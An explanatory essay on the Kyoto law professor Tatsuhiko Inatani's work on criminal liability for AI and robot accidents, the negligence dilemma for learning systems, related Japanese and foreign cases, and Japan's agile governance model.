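# Tatsuhiko Inatani on AI liability, criminal law and agile governance

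## Who is Tatsuhiko Inatani, and what problem does the work address?

Tatsuhiko Inatani (稲谷龍彦) is a professor of law at Kyoto University who works on corporate crime and AI governance. Inatani argues that criminal law, which focuses on individual blame, deals badly with accidents caused by AI systems, and that the law would work better if it pressed companies to disclose and fix what went wrong. Inatani also sat on the Japanese government study group that developed "agile governance", a model in which those who build and run a system keep reassessing its risks and adjusting it.

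### From police powers to companies to machines

Inatani earned a professional law degree at Kyoto University in 2008 and joined the law school's staff that April, becoming an associate professor in 2011 and a full professor in March 2021. Inatani spent 2013–14 at the law school of Sciences Po in Paris and 2014–15 in the political science department of the University of Chicago. Since September 2019 Inatani has also been a visiting researcher at the AI centre of RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. These dates come from Kyoto University's *Inatani, Tatsuhiko*, a staff profile that also shows how Inatani's research subjects changed.

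Inatani wrote about privacy in criminal procedure before he wrote about AI. The subject concerns how far the police and prosecutors may pry into people's lives. He published an eight-part article on it between April 2011 and September 2013, and a book in December 2017. Both carry the subtitle "For Due Process and Deliberative Democracy". Deliberative democracy is relevant to his later work because he has continued to ask who should set a rule as well as what the rule should be.

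By the time the book appeared, Inatani was already working extensively on corporate crime. His seven-part series, "The Impact of DPA/NPA on the Modern Criminal Justice", ran from January 2017 to December 2020. It is about the American deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), a contract in which a prosecutor postpones charges while a company admits the facts, cooperates, pays and reforms. (An NPA is a non-prosecution agreement, which is closely related.) Inatani was interested in DPAs as more than a way to collect fines, and the series examines what happens to criminal justice as a whole once prosecutors start bargaining with companies over their internal reform.

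Inatani began writing about AI and robots at about the same time. In 2017 Inatani contributed a chapter on criminal regulation and the "moralising of technology", a phrase from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. Articles followed on criminal rules for AI-equipped devices (2019) and criminal liability for robot accidents (2020). The two lines of work overlapped. Inatani held a research grant from 2016 to 2020 on using criminal justice to reform companies, and its keywords include both deferred prosecution and the psychology of human agency. In *Coexisting with AI and robots*, a short statement of aims, Inatani describes modern jurisprudence as a product of nineteenth-century Europe that takes autonomous individuals as its starting point, and doubts that this still works when technology shapes what people do. In 2025 Inatani co-wrote a conference paper, *Simulating a Specialist Using LLM*,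 a case study in modelling a law professor with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### The Japan–UK project

The largest AI research project in Inatani's work was a joint one with Britain, which ran from January 2020 to September 2023 and was funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. According to JST's official outline, *Rule of Law in the Age of AI*, the project examined how the law should divide liability when a person and an intelligent machine act together and somebody gets hurt. Existing theory places liability on the human, on the assumption that the human is independent of the machine. The project started from evidence that the machine's behaviour influences the human's.

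Inatani led the Japanese side of the project and the psychologist Phillip Morgan of Cardiff University led the British side, according to the funding note in *Warning benefits and pitfalls of anthropomorphising autonomous vehicles*, one of the resulting papers. Cardiff brought expertise in how self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots affect people's sense of being in control. In Japan, lawyers, economists and philosophers worked under Inatani at Kyoto, the roboticist Minoru Asada ran an engineering and psychology group at Osaka University, and the anthropologist Hirofumi Katsuno ran a third group at Doshisha University. The project overlapped a good deal with a Robotics Society of Japan committee on law and ethics that Inatani chaired. The committee's members included philosophers, engineers and a novelist, according to its annual report, *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書* (Inatani and Asada,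 2021).

The teams had planned to put people in driving simulators, but the pandemic forced them to switch to online surveys and experiments. Inatani presents the results in the final report, *マルチ・スピーシーズ社会における法的責任分配原理* ("Principles for distributing legal liability in multi-species societies", with autonomous machines counted among the species). In the most striking result, British respondents traced accidents involving self-driving cars to a few fairly obvious causes and assigned relatively little blame overall, while Japanese respondents also considered less obvious causes and assigned more blame in total. Inatani connects this with older research that contrasts analytic, individualist thinking in the West with holistic, relational thinking in East Asia. He warns that the British may handle accidents with system-wide causes poorly, and that the Japanese, judging with hindsight, may blame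 whoever the law holds responsible too much. The report gives the direction of the difference but no effect sizes, and culture is only one possible explanation for a gap between two online samples.

In a different sort of experiment, Asada's group had participants play a repeated game for money against a person, a robot or a computer. Each side could ask for a lot or give way. If both asked, both paid a fine; if both gave way, neither earned anything; if only one asked, that side got a reward. The researchers rigged the game so that the participant always lost, then asked whose fault it was. Participants blamed the human opponent more than either machine, and the robot's appearance made no difference. The group attributes this to people expecting some decency from a human but none from a machine.

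In *The Blame Game*, Cardiff psychologists Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. They gave 206 people 18 invented traffic incidents, ranging in severity from near misses upwards, in which either a human or an autonomous system controlled the car. People usually blamed the autonomous system more than the human for the same action. Both findings could well be true, because being hit by a car is different from losing a game to an ungenerous computer, and people may expect safety from a machine even if they do not expect kindness. So a legislature cannot rely on a simple rule such as "people blame machines less".

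Inatani's group worked with cognitive psychologists to study the low-prevalence effect, the tendency of people watching for something rare to miss it when it appears. Inatani infers that the better an autonomous machine performs, the harder it will be for its human supervisor to manage the remaining failures. This is a problem for any law that relies on a person to step in at the last moment.

On the legal side, the project produced seven papers and two co-written books, and Inatani reports that some of this writing contributed to the government's work on agile governance. In the funder JST's post-project evaluation, *研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2024), the reviewers judged the results sufficient but found that the mathematical modelling and the concrete legal proposals still needed work. They also wanted safeguards against developers becoming careless because they can always fix things later, an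 objection that concerns a central part of Inatani's programme. The collaboration has continued since the grant ended, and Inatani is a co-author of two papers from 2026. *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues) compares British and Japanese reactions to how well a vehicle is prepared for cyber incidents and how well the response goes. *Should AI be allowed to break the law* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues) examines whether the public would accept a self-driving car that uses its discretion.

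### Accidents without a faulty part

Nearly all of this work is set in the context of Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a future society that joins digital and physical systems to solve social problems and support growth. The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA, 2021) says that the government has promoted the idea since 2016, and that in such a society the results of AI analysis will act directly on the physical world. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 2022) hopes the technology will ease problems such as an ageing population, migration to cities and weak growth. In *人・法・ロボット* ("Human, law, robot"), Inatani (2023) says the government has in mind uses such as drones and self-driving vehicles that deliver goods, and robots that let a surgeon help with an operation in a remote district.

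Each of these is a cyber-physical system, in which software, often including AI, senses and acts on the physical world. A computer-controlled lift also fits that description but needs no new theory of law. For Inatani, two further features make the difference. The first is that AI learns from data and adjusts its behaviour statistically, so the system can change after it leaves the factory. The second is that these systems are connected to others. A self-driving car may depend on road sensors, map services and traffic signals, each a complex system with its own operator. Engineers call a large system made up of independent systems a "system of systems". Its parts can interact in ways that cause accidents even when none of them is faulty.

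In the lecture slides *アジャイル・ガバナンス* ("Agile governance"), Inatani (2024) uses the loss of a NASA Mars probe to show that such accidents happen. On Inatani's account, the engineers had built every component perfectly, but the components interacted unexpectedly in an environment that nobody knew well, and the probe crashed. Each component could have passed inspection and the probe would still have crashed, because the fault lay in how the components worked together under those conditions. Inatani does not name the probe or describe the interaction, so the example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

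The same thing could happen on a road. In an invented example, a roadside sensor saves power at night by reporting less often, and a self-driving car treats a lack of reports as an empty road. Both meet their specifications, but together they result in the car failing to slow down for a pedestrian. In *意見書*, a written opinion for a government working group on self-driving cars, Inatani (2024) gives this kind of interaction between a car and smart infrastructure as a reason to re-examine the existing liability rules. Inatani's earlier slides, *刑事法 ver. 2.0* ("Criminal law ver. 2.0", 2021), describe a "butterfly effect" in connected systems, where a change in one small part can have consequences for the whole that nobody could foresee at the outset.

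### What the law asks after an accident

A lawyer applying ordinary legal concepts to the hypothetical crash will probably begin with negligence, which is a failure to take care against a harm that was both foreseeable and avoidable. If the sensor's maker had no way of knowing how cars would respond to the absence of a signal, it is hard to call that maker careless, and the same goes for the car's maker.

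Strict liability, which is liability for causing harm whether or not anyone was at fault, avoids that difficulty. American product law is the usual example. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that courts there usually do not consider how much care the manufacturer took. Manufacturers are still not liable for every injury, since the law sorts claims by the kind of defect in the product (in its design, manufacture or warnings), and there may be no defect when two sound products combine badly.

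Those rules decide who pays compensation. Punishment also requires personal blame, under what Japanese lawyers call 責任主義, the culpability principle. A company that pays damages for an accident it could not have prevented can insure against the cost or pass it on in its prices. Convicting a person for the same accident is different, because a conviction condemns them. Strict liability is therefore acceptable enough in civil law but hard to justify in criminal law. Inatani wants to use a form of it in a new system of sanctions, and he acknowledges this tension.

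Japan's Penal Code follows the principle closely. Article 211 punishes professional negligence resulting in death or injury with up to five years' imprisonment. "Professional" covers risky activities that a person carries on regularly, as well as paid work. A separate statute now covers negligent driving and allows up to seven years. Both offences apply only to human beings, because a company can commit a crime in Japan only where a statute specifically provides for it, and neither offence has such a provision. Typically, the provision is a clause that fines the business alongside the employee who broke the rule. Prosecutors who want to punish someone for a death must therefore find an engineer, a manager or a driver who was personally careless. The Digital Agency's *Third Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Examining a Framework for Social* (2024) included the current state of the professional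 negligence offence on its agenda for discussing self-driving cars.

A fatal accident in Japan has already raised the question of how these rules apply to automation. On 29 April 2018, two cars collided in the third lane of the Tomei Expressway, and a vehicle behind them stopped. A motorcyclist riding in a group saw the stopped vehicle too late, ran into it and fell. A Tesla then approached in the same lane behind another car, which moved left to avoid the obstruction. The Tesla continued straight and accelerated, killing one of the riders waiting near the fallen motorcycle and injuring two more. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance function, was on at the time, according to the Japanese society of automotive engineers (JSAE) report *技術会議活動レポート* (2023).

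The case led to a criminal trial, and Inatani was giving talks on it by June 2020. Other criminal lawyers also discussed it, including Imai (2021), who uses it in *自動運転車による事故と刑事責任* to introduce the wider problem of criminal liability for automated driving. The Tesla's Autopilot was a "Level 2" system, which steers and controls speed while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road, so the driver was the obvious person to investigate. If a driverless taxi caused the same death, there would be no driver to prosecute. Matsumiya (2021), in *自動運転をめぐる刑事法的諸問題*, considers who else might be liable for such an accident under civil or criminal law: the car's owner, its manufacturer, the developer of the control program, whoever supplied the data, and the state or local authority.

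## Why does Inatani think criminal law fails when AI causes harm?

Inatani argues that the current legal test for negligence produces bad results when a machine learns from data. He also makes a philosophical objection, that modern criminal law is based on a kind of person who does not exist. A reader can accept the legal objection without the philosophical one. Several Japanese criminal lawyers share some of his concern but reject his remedy.

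### The negligence dilemma

The AI in a self-driving car learns to recognise pedestrians from data, not from rules that people write, so nobody can list in advance the pedestrians it will fail to recognise. Its developers can still measure how often it fails. In his 2024 slides, Inatani calls this a "known unknown": developers know that the system will sometimes do serious harm, but cannot foresee what form the harm will take.

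Negligence requires foreseeable harm, so a court has to decide exactly what the developers should have foreseen. In a hypothetical case, a company runs driverless taxis, and its tests show that the software misses a pedestrian about once in ten million encounters. The taxis meet 50 million pedestrians a year, so the company expects about five misses a year. One wet night, a taxi hits a man pushing a bicycle under a large umbrella because the software mistook the shape for a road sign.

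If knowing that the software would fail to detect someone is enough to make the engineers negligent, they will be negligent after every such accident, however good the software becomes, and even if human drivers would have hit fifty people in the same 50 million encounters. Under that rule, the only sure way for them to avoid a conviction is to keep the taxis off the road.

Now suppose that engineers are negligent only if they could have foreseen this particular accident, including the umbrella. Then they are never negligent, and neither are the engineers at a rival firm that skipped half the testing and whose taxis fail to detect fifty people a year. The rival spends less, charges lower fares and takes the customers, which Inatani describes as bad money driving out good.

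Something similar happens with much simpler technology. Nezu (2021), in *AI技術を巡る刑法的問題の概説と解決の試み*, cites Japanese transport ministry figures that list 340 reports of trouble with automatic brakes in 2017. In 88 of them the brakes failed to work properly, and 72 of these ended in an accident. In another 249 the brakes came on when there was no danger, causing ten accidents. The figures are counts of reports, not failure rates, but they show how a manufacturer can know that some brakes will fail without knowing which car will be next.

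The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because negligence requires both that the harm was foreseeable and that the accused failed to take a precaution the law required. A company that expected five misses, tested thoroughly and made its taxis drive slowly in the rain might have done everything anyone could ask of it, and criminal law has a doctrine for such cases.

### Why not let courts set an acceptable level of danger?

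Under the doctrine of "permitted risk" (許された危険), a dangerous but useful activity, such as surgery or ordinary driving, is lawful as long as the people doing it keep the danger to an acceptable level. A court could decide that five misses in 50 million encounters is acceptable but fifty is not, or that every taxi company must run certain tests. It could then acquit the careful company and convict its careless rival.

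Inatani does not trust courts to set the standard well. A judge would have to specify either a list of duties or a numerical threshold, but a company, especially a global one, knows far more about its system than the judge does. The standard would also go out of date quickly because developers keep changing the software.

Inatani uses the Road Traffic Act to show how much can depend on a rule's wording. Under Article 37, a driver turning right at a junction, which in Japan means crossing the oncoming lane, must not obstruct vehicles going straight on or turning left. If "obstruct" includes making an oncoming car slow down, he argues, automated driving becomes extremely difficult to achieve, so whoever interprets the word may decide the technology's future without intending to.

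This weakness is real, but it predates AI. Courts already use expert witnesses when they judge surgeons and aircraft engineers. Inatani's objection is strongest where nearly everyone who understands the system works for the defendant.

### Can negligence law be repaired?

Takuya Hihara (2022), in *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（2）*, rejects Inatani's alternative and would rather rework negligence. The alternative would need a new system of corporate sanctions and a different idea of what punishment is for. Hihara thinks those hurdles are too high, and cites Kawaguchi (2022), *ロボット・AIに対する刑罰をめぐる最近の議論*, for the same point.

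Japanese courts have found some middle ground between the two readings of the taxi case. In 1976 the Sapporo High Court ruled, in a case about an electric scalpel, that a vague sense of unease is not enough for negligence. The accused must have been able to foresee the specific kind of harm and the basic part of how it would happen. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled on a railway tunnel fire in which current had flowed along a carbonised path. It was enough that the defendant could have foreseen that current flowing for a long time in the wrong place might start a fire, even though he could not have foreseen the unusual way the path formed and carried the current.

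By that standard, it would be enough that the taxi engineers could have foreseen trouble with pedestrians whose outlines are partly hidden, even if they could not have foreseen the umbrella. They would be negligent if they knew of that weakness and ignored it, but not if they had no sign of it.

This answers part of Inatani's dilemma, but it leaves judges wide discretion, because a court that describes the accident abstractly enough can nearly always call it foreseeable. Hihara reads the case law as allowing a court to find foreseeability even when a driver-assistance system behaves unexpectedly, but also warns against extending negligence liability too far.

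Hihara responds more bluntly to the claim that nobody can predict what an AI will do. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable, because their unpredictability is the reason for the duty of care. The analogy refutes the idea that developers should escape liability merely because their system surprised them. It does not settle the taxi case, because the taxis may kill fewer people than human drivers would, while a tiger in the street has no benefits to weigh against the danger.

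A German case that Hihara discusses at length is a bigger problem for Inatani's argument. From 1980, people who used a certain leather spray fell ill, some with fluid in the lungs. The manufacturer investigated but could not find the harmful substance. On 12 May 1981 its directors decided to improve the warnings and keep selling the spray. A trial court convicted the directors of negligently causing four earlier injuries, and of intentional offences for 38 injuries after the meeting. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice held that a court can find that a product caused harm without identifying the substance, if it can rule out other causes. It also held that the makers had a duty to recall the spray.

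Those directors were in much the same position as an AI developer; they knew that their product was hurting people but did not know how. The court did not need to ask what they could have foreseen at launch, because they were at fault for what they did once the reports came in. A prosecutor could treat the taxi company's second umbrella accident the same way. But somebody still has to get hurt first, and the prosecutor still has to find out what the company knew.

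Hihara also wants legislators to spell out the duties of people who use AI, since judges and users often cannot master the technology. The Road Traffic Act already does this for driverless services by listing what a supervisor must do. The supervisor does not count as a driver, so the offence of negligent driving does not apply, but Hihara suggests that prosecutors could use the listed duties to build a case of professional negligence. Inatani and Hihara disagree about whether anyone outside the company can write a standard good enough to punish people by. Inatani's objection to judge-made standards applies to these lists too, because they can also go out of date.

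### Blaming the person nearest the machine

The Tomei Expressway case shows how existing law applies when there is a driver. According to Hihara's account of the Yokohama District Court's March 2020 judgment, the driver became very sleepy about five minutes before the crash and drove past several emergency bays. The court held that the driver should have stopped. It also calculated that an awake driver who braked 19 metres from the motorcycle would have stopped in time.

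The defence argued that people who drive with an assistance system trust it, so they notice danger later than other drivers do. They react when the car does something odd, and by then it may be too late. This argument is central to Inatani's concerns, but the court did not accept it. Hihara thinks the court should have taken it into account, and also criticises the court for giving the system's malfunction no weight in sentencing.

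The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the operator can likewise absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the company behind it. A 2018 death in the United States is a better example than the Tokyo-bound Tesla driver, who fell asleep at the wheel, which is a serious fault in any car. An Uber test vehicle driving itself on a public road killed a pedestrian, and in August 2020 prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as Hihara (2023) recounts in the dissertation *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題*. The driver pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

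Inatani's main objection to prosecuting individuals is that people learn very little from it. In a published discussion that Hihara quotes, Inatani describes an employee who is punished for doing what is reasonable in the position where the company has put them. If the company doesn't change, the next person in the job will do the same thing. He adds that quality violations have continued at some companies even after courts punished the people responsible for serious product accidents.

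That is a good argument against punishing only the employee. It is weaker against punishing a senior manager who had the power to change the company, and weaker still against convicting the Tesla driver, since other drivers may well have learned from that case not to rely on Autopilot when they are tired.

Some psychological research supports Inatani's view of supervisors. People watching for something rare tend to miss it, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Kanizawa (2017), a Kyoto University study titled *視覚探索における出現頻度効果の検証*, found the effect even in a task designed to remove one suspected cause, the habit of answering "nothing there". In October 2022, Yoshiyuki Ueda, Inatani and six colleagues presented an experiment on whether the effect varies with age and whether an intervention can reduce it. In the project's final report, Inatani concludes from the group's work that a law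 which considers only relations between humans may not function, because the machine is changing what the humans can do. The report gives no miss rates, so it is hard to know how much the effect would matter for someone supervising a taxi.

Inatani also draws on the joint survey with Cardiff. According to Inatani's report for fiscal 2021, participants imagined sitting in the passenger seat while either a self-driving system or an experienced driver dealt with one of six hazards, such as a deer or a child. The outcome was a near miss, a minor accident or a serious one. Inatani infers from the British and Japanese answers that a law based on tracing a single chain of causes to one culprit will encourage bad judgements in both countries. This inference goes well beyond the data, because the survey measured how people assign blame for imaginary accidents, whereas judges hear evidence and have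 to give reasons.

### The person that modern law assumes

Inatani thinks a court would expect people to do something they are known to be bad at because modern law rests on the idea of an autonomous individual. In the 2023 article on humans, law and robots, he describes this individual as someone who can use reason to tell whether an act is right, and free will to choose it. A state formed by agreement among such people then makes rules that any of them could recognise as correct. Inatani admits that this is a rather forced simplification of a varied tradition.

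He thinks cognitive science has made the picture hard to believe, because people make systematic mistakes and can process only so much information. He also objects on political grounds, citing his 2020 chapter on criminal responsibility after humanism, *ポスト・ヒューマニズムにおける刑事責任*. Feminist and postcolonial thinkers have argued that supposedly universal ideas of human nature are products of history, so a society that wants to serve many kinds of people should be wary of basing its law on one of them.

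Inatani uses "humanism" to mean the belief that a free person stands apart from things and controls them. According to the final report, this belief leaves modern law with room only for subjects, who act, and objects, which people act on. When a machine influences its user without the user noticing and there is an accident, the law can treat the user as a subject and demand that they resist an influence they were not aware of. Or it can treat the user as an object and the designer as the subject, and demand that the designer predict every way the machine might affect people. Inatani considers both demands impossible to meet.

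Inatani turns to two thinkers for a better account. One is Verbeek, the philosopher of "moralising technology", who argues that technologies help to shape moral choices. One of Verbeek's best-known examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan can reveal an abnormality before birth, so parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. They make that decision themselves, but they would not have faced it without the scan.

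The French thinker Bruno Latour goes further and drops the distinction between people and things when describing who or what acts. Kakizaki (2025) explains in *技術的媒介における行為性の再考* that, for Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference to something else. A speed bump is an actor because it makes cars slow down, and so is an automatic door closer.

Inatani takes from Latour the idea that people and technology form a "collective" whose parts are hard to separate. His project also explored whether autonomous machines could be added as players in a game-theory model of how institutions develop. From Verbeek, he takes the warning that if people accept machines without examining how the machines affect them, the result is technocracy, in which technology determines how people live. Inatani therefore wants people to keep deciding together how technology should shape them, rather than have the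 law give in to it.

Inatani develops this into a proposal for criminal law in "'Moralizing Technology' and Criminal Law Theory", a chapter in *Law and Technology in a Global Digital Society* (2022). He argues that criminal law should stop focusing exclusively on the human will, take account of the "hybrid" of subject and object, and distribute responsibility to humans and non-humans through a democratic process.

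The 2023 article compares robots with dogs. People and dogs influence each other, and Inatani suggests treating robots as companions too, instead of insisting that they remain tools under human control. A robot that affects its owner's feelings or decisions would be welcome as long as it helps the owner live better. He contrasts this with the European Union's AI legislation, then in draft, which required human oversight of high-risk systems. The comparison suits a care robot better than a self-driving taxi, because a person hit by the taxi has no relationship with it.

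### Does influence remove blame?

A person influenced by a machine may still be to blame. Influence comes in degrees, and the Tesla driver could still have pulled over. Latour's definition of an actor does little to settle who should be liable. The umbrella in the taxi case counts as an actor because it made a difference to the accident, but nobody would hold it responsible. A lawyer needs some further reason to hold one actor liable rather than another.

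Inatani's 2023 claim about blame is narrower than the philosophy around it. He argues that when machines and surroundings strongly and unavoidably shape what a person perceives, holding that person liable for an obvious mistake will not improve the system and may do harm. This claim is about whether punishment is useful, so a judge who believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment could accept it and still convict. Inatani's own scheme also allows for prosecuting individuals who behave especially badly. His position is best understood as a case for punishing individuals less often, and it does not require giving up the idea of free will.

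Inatani's doubt that individuals can calculate coolly is also hard to reconcile with his remedy, which expects companies to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of preventing them. Companies are still run by people, though they may be better at this calculation because they can employ specialists and keep records.

### What would it mean to hold a machine responsible?

Inatani rejects the usual case for making robots legal persons who answer for themselves. The 2024 chapter *Legal Being* argues that people who want legal personality for autonomous robots have not escaped humanism, because they keep the old model of the independent individual and add robots to it. Inatani instead proposes a category of "legal being", along with "strategic attribution" of liability. "Strategic" suggests that the law would place liability where it does some good, without first having to find a free agent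 who chose the harm.

Some other Japanese scholars are more willing to consider punishing AI. Nezu (2022), in *AI責任肯定論の動向*, says that it has become difficult to assume from the outset that AI cannot be responsible. According to Hihara's survey of the debate, Imai would accept punishing AI, by changing its algorithm, once it is capable enough to count as a member of society, while Fukamachi would refuse unless people came to see AI as a true equal. Hihara opposes the idea, partly because an AI does not form a will of its own and partly because the humans who should answer for an accident could blame the AI to avoid responsibility.

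In 1386 a court in Falaise, France, had a sow maimed and hanged for killing a child. The European Review of Books essay *The art of losing* uses the case to illustrate the persistent urge in criminal law to find someone to blame. Inatani wants to get away from that urge, so "distributing responsibility to non-humans" can hardly mean prosecuting a robot. The most practical reading is that after an accident the law should require changes to the machine as well as to the people around it. For instance, the taxi company would have to retrain the software on partly hidden pedestrians.

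In the workshop this would look much like Imai's punishment, except that nobody has to pretend the software is guilty. It also leaves open how much each party should bear, a gap that JST's reviewers noticed too. Hihara worried that proposals to punish AI would let people hide behind the machine. The same worry would apply here if the law did not say who must carry out the changes and pay for them. Inatani's concrete proposals make the company responsible for both.

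## What is agile governance, and what part did Inatani play in it?

Under agile governance, a company helps write the standard for its own AI, together with the people the system affects. The company's help is needed if nobody outside it can write a good enough standard. Inatani helped develop this model but did not invent it. The Japanese government has adopted it as a principle for reforming regulation, although Japanese law follows it only in part.

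### Why Inatani distrusts rules fixed in advance

Agile governance takes its name from software engineering. A team using the "waterfall" method plans a whole program, designs it, builds it, and finds out at the end whether it works. An agile team releases an early version, sees what goes wrong and changes it. Inatani called existing law a waterfall system in a September 2023 talk, which appears in the *Report on the Workshop Discursive and Material Dimensions of the Digital Transformation* (2024) from NIRA, a Japanese policy institute. In such a system, the central government plans a rule, writes it and hands it down, assuming that people can fully control the things they make and that the rule will cover whatever happens.

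In the 2024 slides, Inatani makes the same two objections to ministries as to judges, that they know less than the company and that their rules soon go out of date. Suppose a ministry made every driverless taxi pass a test on 10,000 photographs of pedestrians. The engineers might already know that their software works well on those photographs but badly on people under umbrellas, and they would have no reason to mention it. By the time the ministry had added umbrellas to the test, the company might have new software with a different weakness. Inatani (2023) goes further in *Human-Law-Robot*, where he thinks it unrealistic to look for rules that, if everyone obeyed them, would prevent trouble with software that learns.

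His examples from the Road Traffic Act are more concrete. Besides the right-turn rule, with its troublesome word "obstruct", he cites Article 75-22, which requires the operator to send someone to the scene immediately when a vehicle has an accident while driving itself. A shuttle bus on one short route can manage that, but a taxi company covering a whole prefecture would need staff within reach of every road, which would use up much of the money it saved on drivers. In the slide's heading, he asks whether this is a new "automatic stamping machine". Japanese offices traditionally approve documents with a personal seal, and a robot that stamps them automates a step the office could drop.

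The rule has a purpose, since a car without a driver has nobody to help an injured passenger or warn oncoming traffic. A better rule might require help to arrive within a set time, whoever provides it. So Article 75-22 is good evidence that legislators can prescribe a method too early, but it doesn't show that they should leave the matter to companies.

### The cycle, step by step

Inatani's 2023 article gives the cycle five steps for whoever develops, introduces or uses the technology. A taxi company would start by assessing how its taxis affect people's wellbeing, for better and worse. Perhaps they get elderly residents to hospital but fail to detect about five pedestrians a year. The company would then set goals based on that assessment, such as cutting the misses to two a year without cancelling the hospital runs. Next it would choose technical measures, such as retraining the software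 and driving more slowly in the rain. It would apply them, monitor the results, and repeat the whole process as often as necessary.

METI (2021) draws this as two loops. In one, a company that misses its goal redesigns the system. In the other, it asks whether the goal still makes sense, because circumstances may have changed. If the hospital moved out of town and the service then carried mostly tourists, two misses a year might be too many. METI also expects the company to tell those affected about its goals, the risks, the results and the remedies available. Those affected include people who never chose the service, such as pedestrians crossing in front of a driverless car.

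Passengers and pedestrians may want different things, so it matters who sets the goals. In Inatani's version, the company sets them and involves other people "as necessary". He insists that the process must be democratic, because happiness is subjective and society needs a democratic way to settle conflicts between people's pursuits of it. In the 2023 talk he warned that a fast response without democratic control risks authoritarianism. But if the company also decides when involving people is necessary, it will be tempted to consult them less when their objections would be costly.

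METI's study group offers a partial solution, in which legislation could set the level of safety and companies could choose how to reach it. Elected politicians would then decide how much danger is tolerable, which is more democratic than leaving it to the taxi company. But the politicians would still need the company's information to choose a sensible figure, so the original difficulty remains.

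People can also be consulted without having any power. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced plans for a high-tech district in Toronto that would collect data about residents' lives. Residents and campaigners objected, and in May 2020 the company cancelled the project. METI attributes the cancellation to those objections and concludes that a company running part of a city must govern it in a way that people trust. Sidewalk Labs itself blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. If METI is right, the residents had influence because they could stop the project, and a right to be consulted would not have given them that power.

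METI's other well-known case concerns Facebook, now Meta. The company's own research found that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made suicidal thoughts worse, and 17% said it made eating disorders worse. In October 2021 a former employee accused the company of knowing about such harms and putting profit first. If the accusation is fair, Facebook monitored the harms but failed to act on what it found. METI takes the case as an argument for protecting whistleblowers. It is also an argument for penalties, because a company can follow the rest of the cycle but avoid making changes that cost it money.

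### Governance of governance

Even if a taxi company runs its own governance cycle well, its risk assessment can become wrong because someone else decides that roadside sensors should report less often at night, perhaps without anyone at the company knowing. "Governance of governance" means coordinating many such cycles, along with the laws, standards and markets around them.

In one possible combination suggested by METI (2021), a statute sets the goal, companies choose the means, customers and communities judge the results, and a neutral body builds the shared infrastructure. The mixture would vary with the danger. A nuclear power station might still need detailed legal rules, while a low-risk product could be left to the market. Where ordinary customers cannot judge safety, a specialist body could certify it. A transport app that combines identity checks, ride matching, payment and driving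 would need this kind of coordination for each function, so that the company doing the driving could rely on information from the others.

Inatani's 2023 article describes coordination as emerging when companies, users and public bodies take part in one another's cycles, without a higher authority imposing it. METI's group puts more weight on design. It wants somebody to draw up an overall plan and considers open public agencies with specialist staff essential. METI's version is more convincing here, because the sensor operator and the taxi company might eventually coordinate by themselves, but possibly only after an accident, while an agency could make them compare their assumptions beforehand. Japan set up the Digital Architecture Design Center for this work in May 2020, and Inatani has served on its advisory board.

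### Inatani's part in a collective work

Chizuru Suga, a METI official who spoke at the same 2023 workshop as Inatani, traced agile governance to a 2017 study group on innovation and law. That group's work led to a proposal for digital reform across 21 business laws and seven ministries. In 2019, METI then set up the Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0 under the economist Noriyuki Yanagawa. Hiroki Habuka, then at METI, led the project and was lead author of the second report.

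The group's first report, METI (2020), proposed replacing detailed rules with laws that state a goal. Companies and other interested groups would write non-binding guidelines on how to reach the goal, and each company would have to explain how it was reaching it. The 2021 report named the model, set out the cycle and added governance of governance. It also arranged the goals in a hierarchy, with happiness and liberty at the top, values such as human rights and democracy below, and concrete targets at the bottom. The 2022 report is more of a practical guide, with cases such as Toronto and Facebook and a part on incentives. Oberlaender, in *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, counts four editions by 2025.

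Inatani's documented contributions are membership of the group, a presentation on liability in August 2020 and later articles under his own name. The presentation came a month after the first report, so it could have influenced only the later ones. The 2021 report redefines liberty to include choosing which technological influences to live under, which sounds much like Inatani's reading of Verbeek. But the report is a collective text, so the similarity doesn't prove that he wrote that passage.

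He and Habuka have since worked together at Kyoto University's law and policy centre, KILAP, where they organised a summer programme on the subject in July 2024. A jointly written chapter in Durante and Pagallo's *The De Gruyter Handbook on Law and Digital Technologies* (2025) presents agile governance to an international readership as the Japanese approach to cyber-physical systems. According to KILAP's *令和6年度共同研究調査報告書* (2025), a report on a year of joint research, AI has merely exposed faults that regulation already had, so the aim should be to revise regulation in general, whether or not a product uses AI, rather than to pass a special AI law.

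Because companies help to write the standards, they may write them to suit themselves. The members METI listed in 2021 were mainly professors, commercial lawyers and people from companies such as NEC, Mercari and NTT Communications. None came from a consumer group, a trade union or an organisation for accident victims. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, points out that a later government commission, which prepared the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, did include civil-society organisations. She also says that companies invited onto such commissions become implicitly committed to the resulting guidelines. She counts this as one reason guidelines work in Japan, but companies may also comply because they made sure the guidelines required little of them.

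In a preface to the 2020 report, Yanagawa notes that bank regulators have long had to cope with companies that know more than the government. That precedent is mixed. International rules agreed in 2004 let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, but after the 2008 financial crisis regulators limited how far those models could lower the figure.

Inatani replies to the worry about capture that companies have the information anyway, so the law should give them a reason to use it well and share it. In 2023 he described plans under discussion to certify products and companies, and to change civil and criminal liability so that those who ran the cycle seriously would benefit and those who did not would face heavier sanctions. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on laws that Japan had not yet passed.

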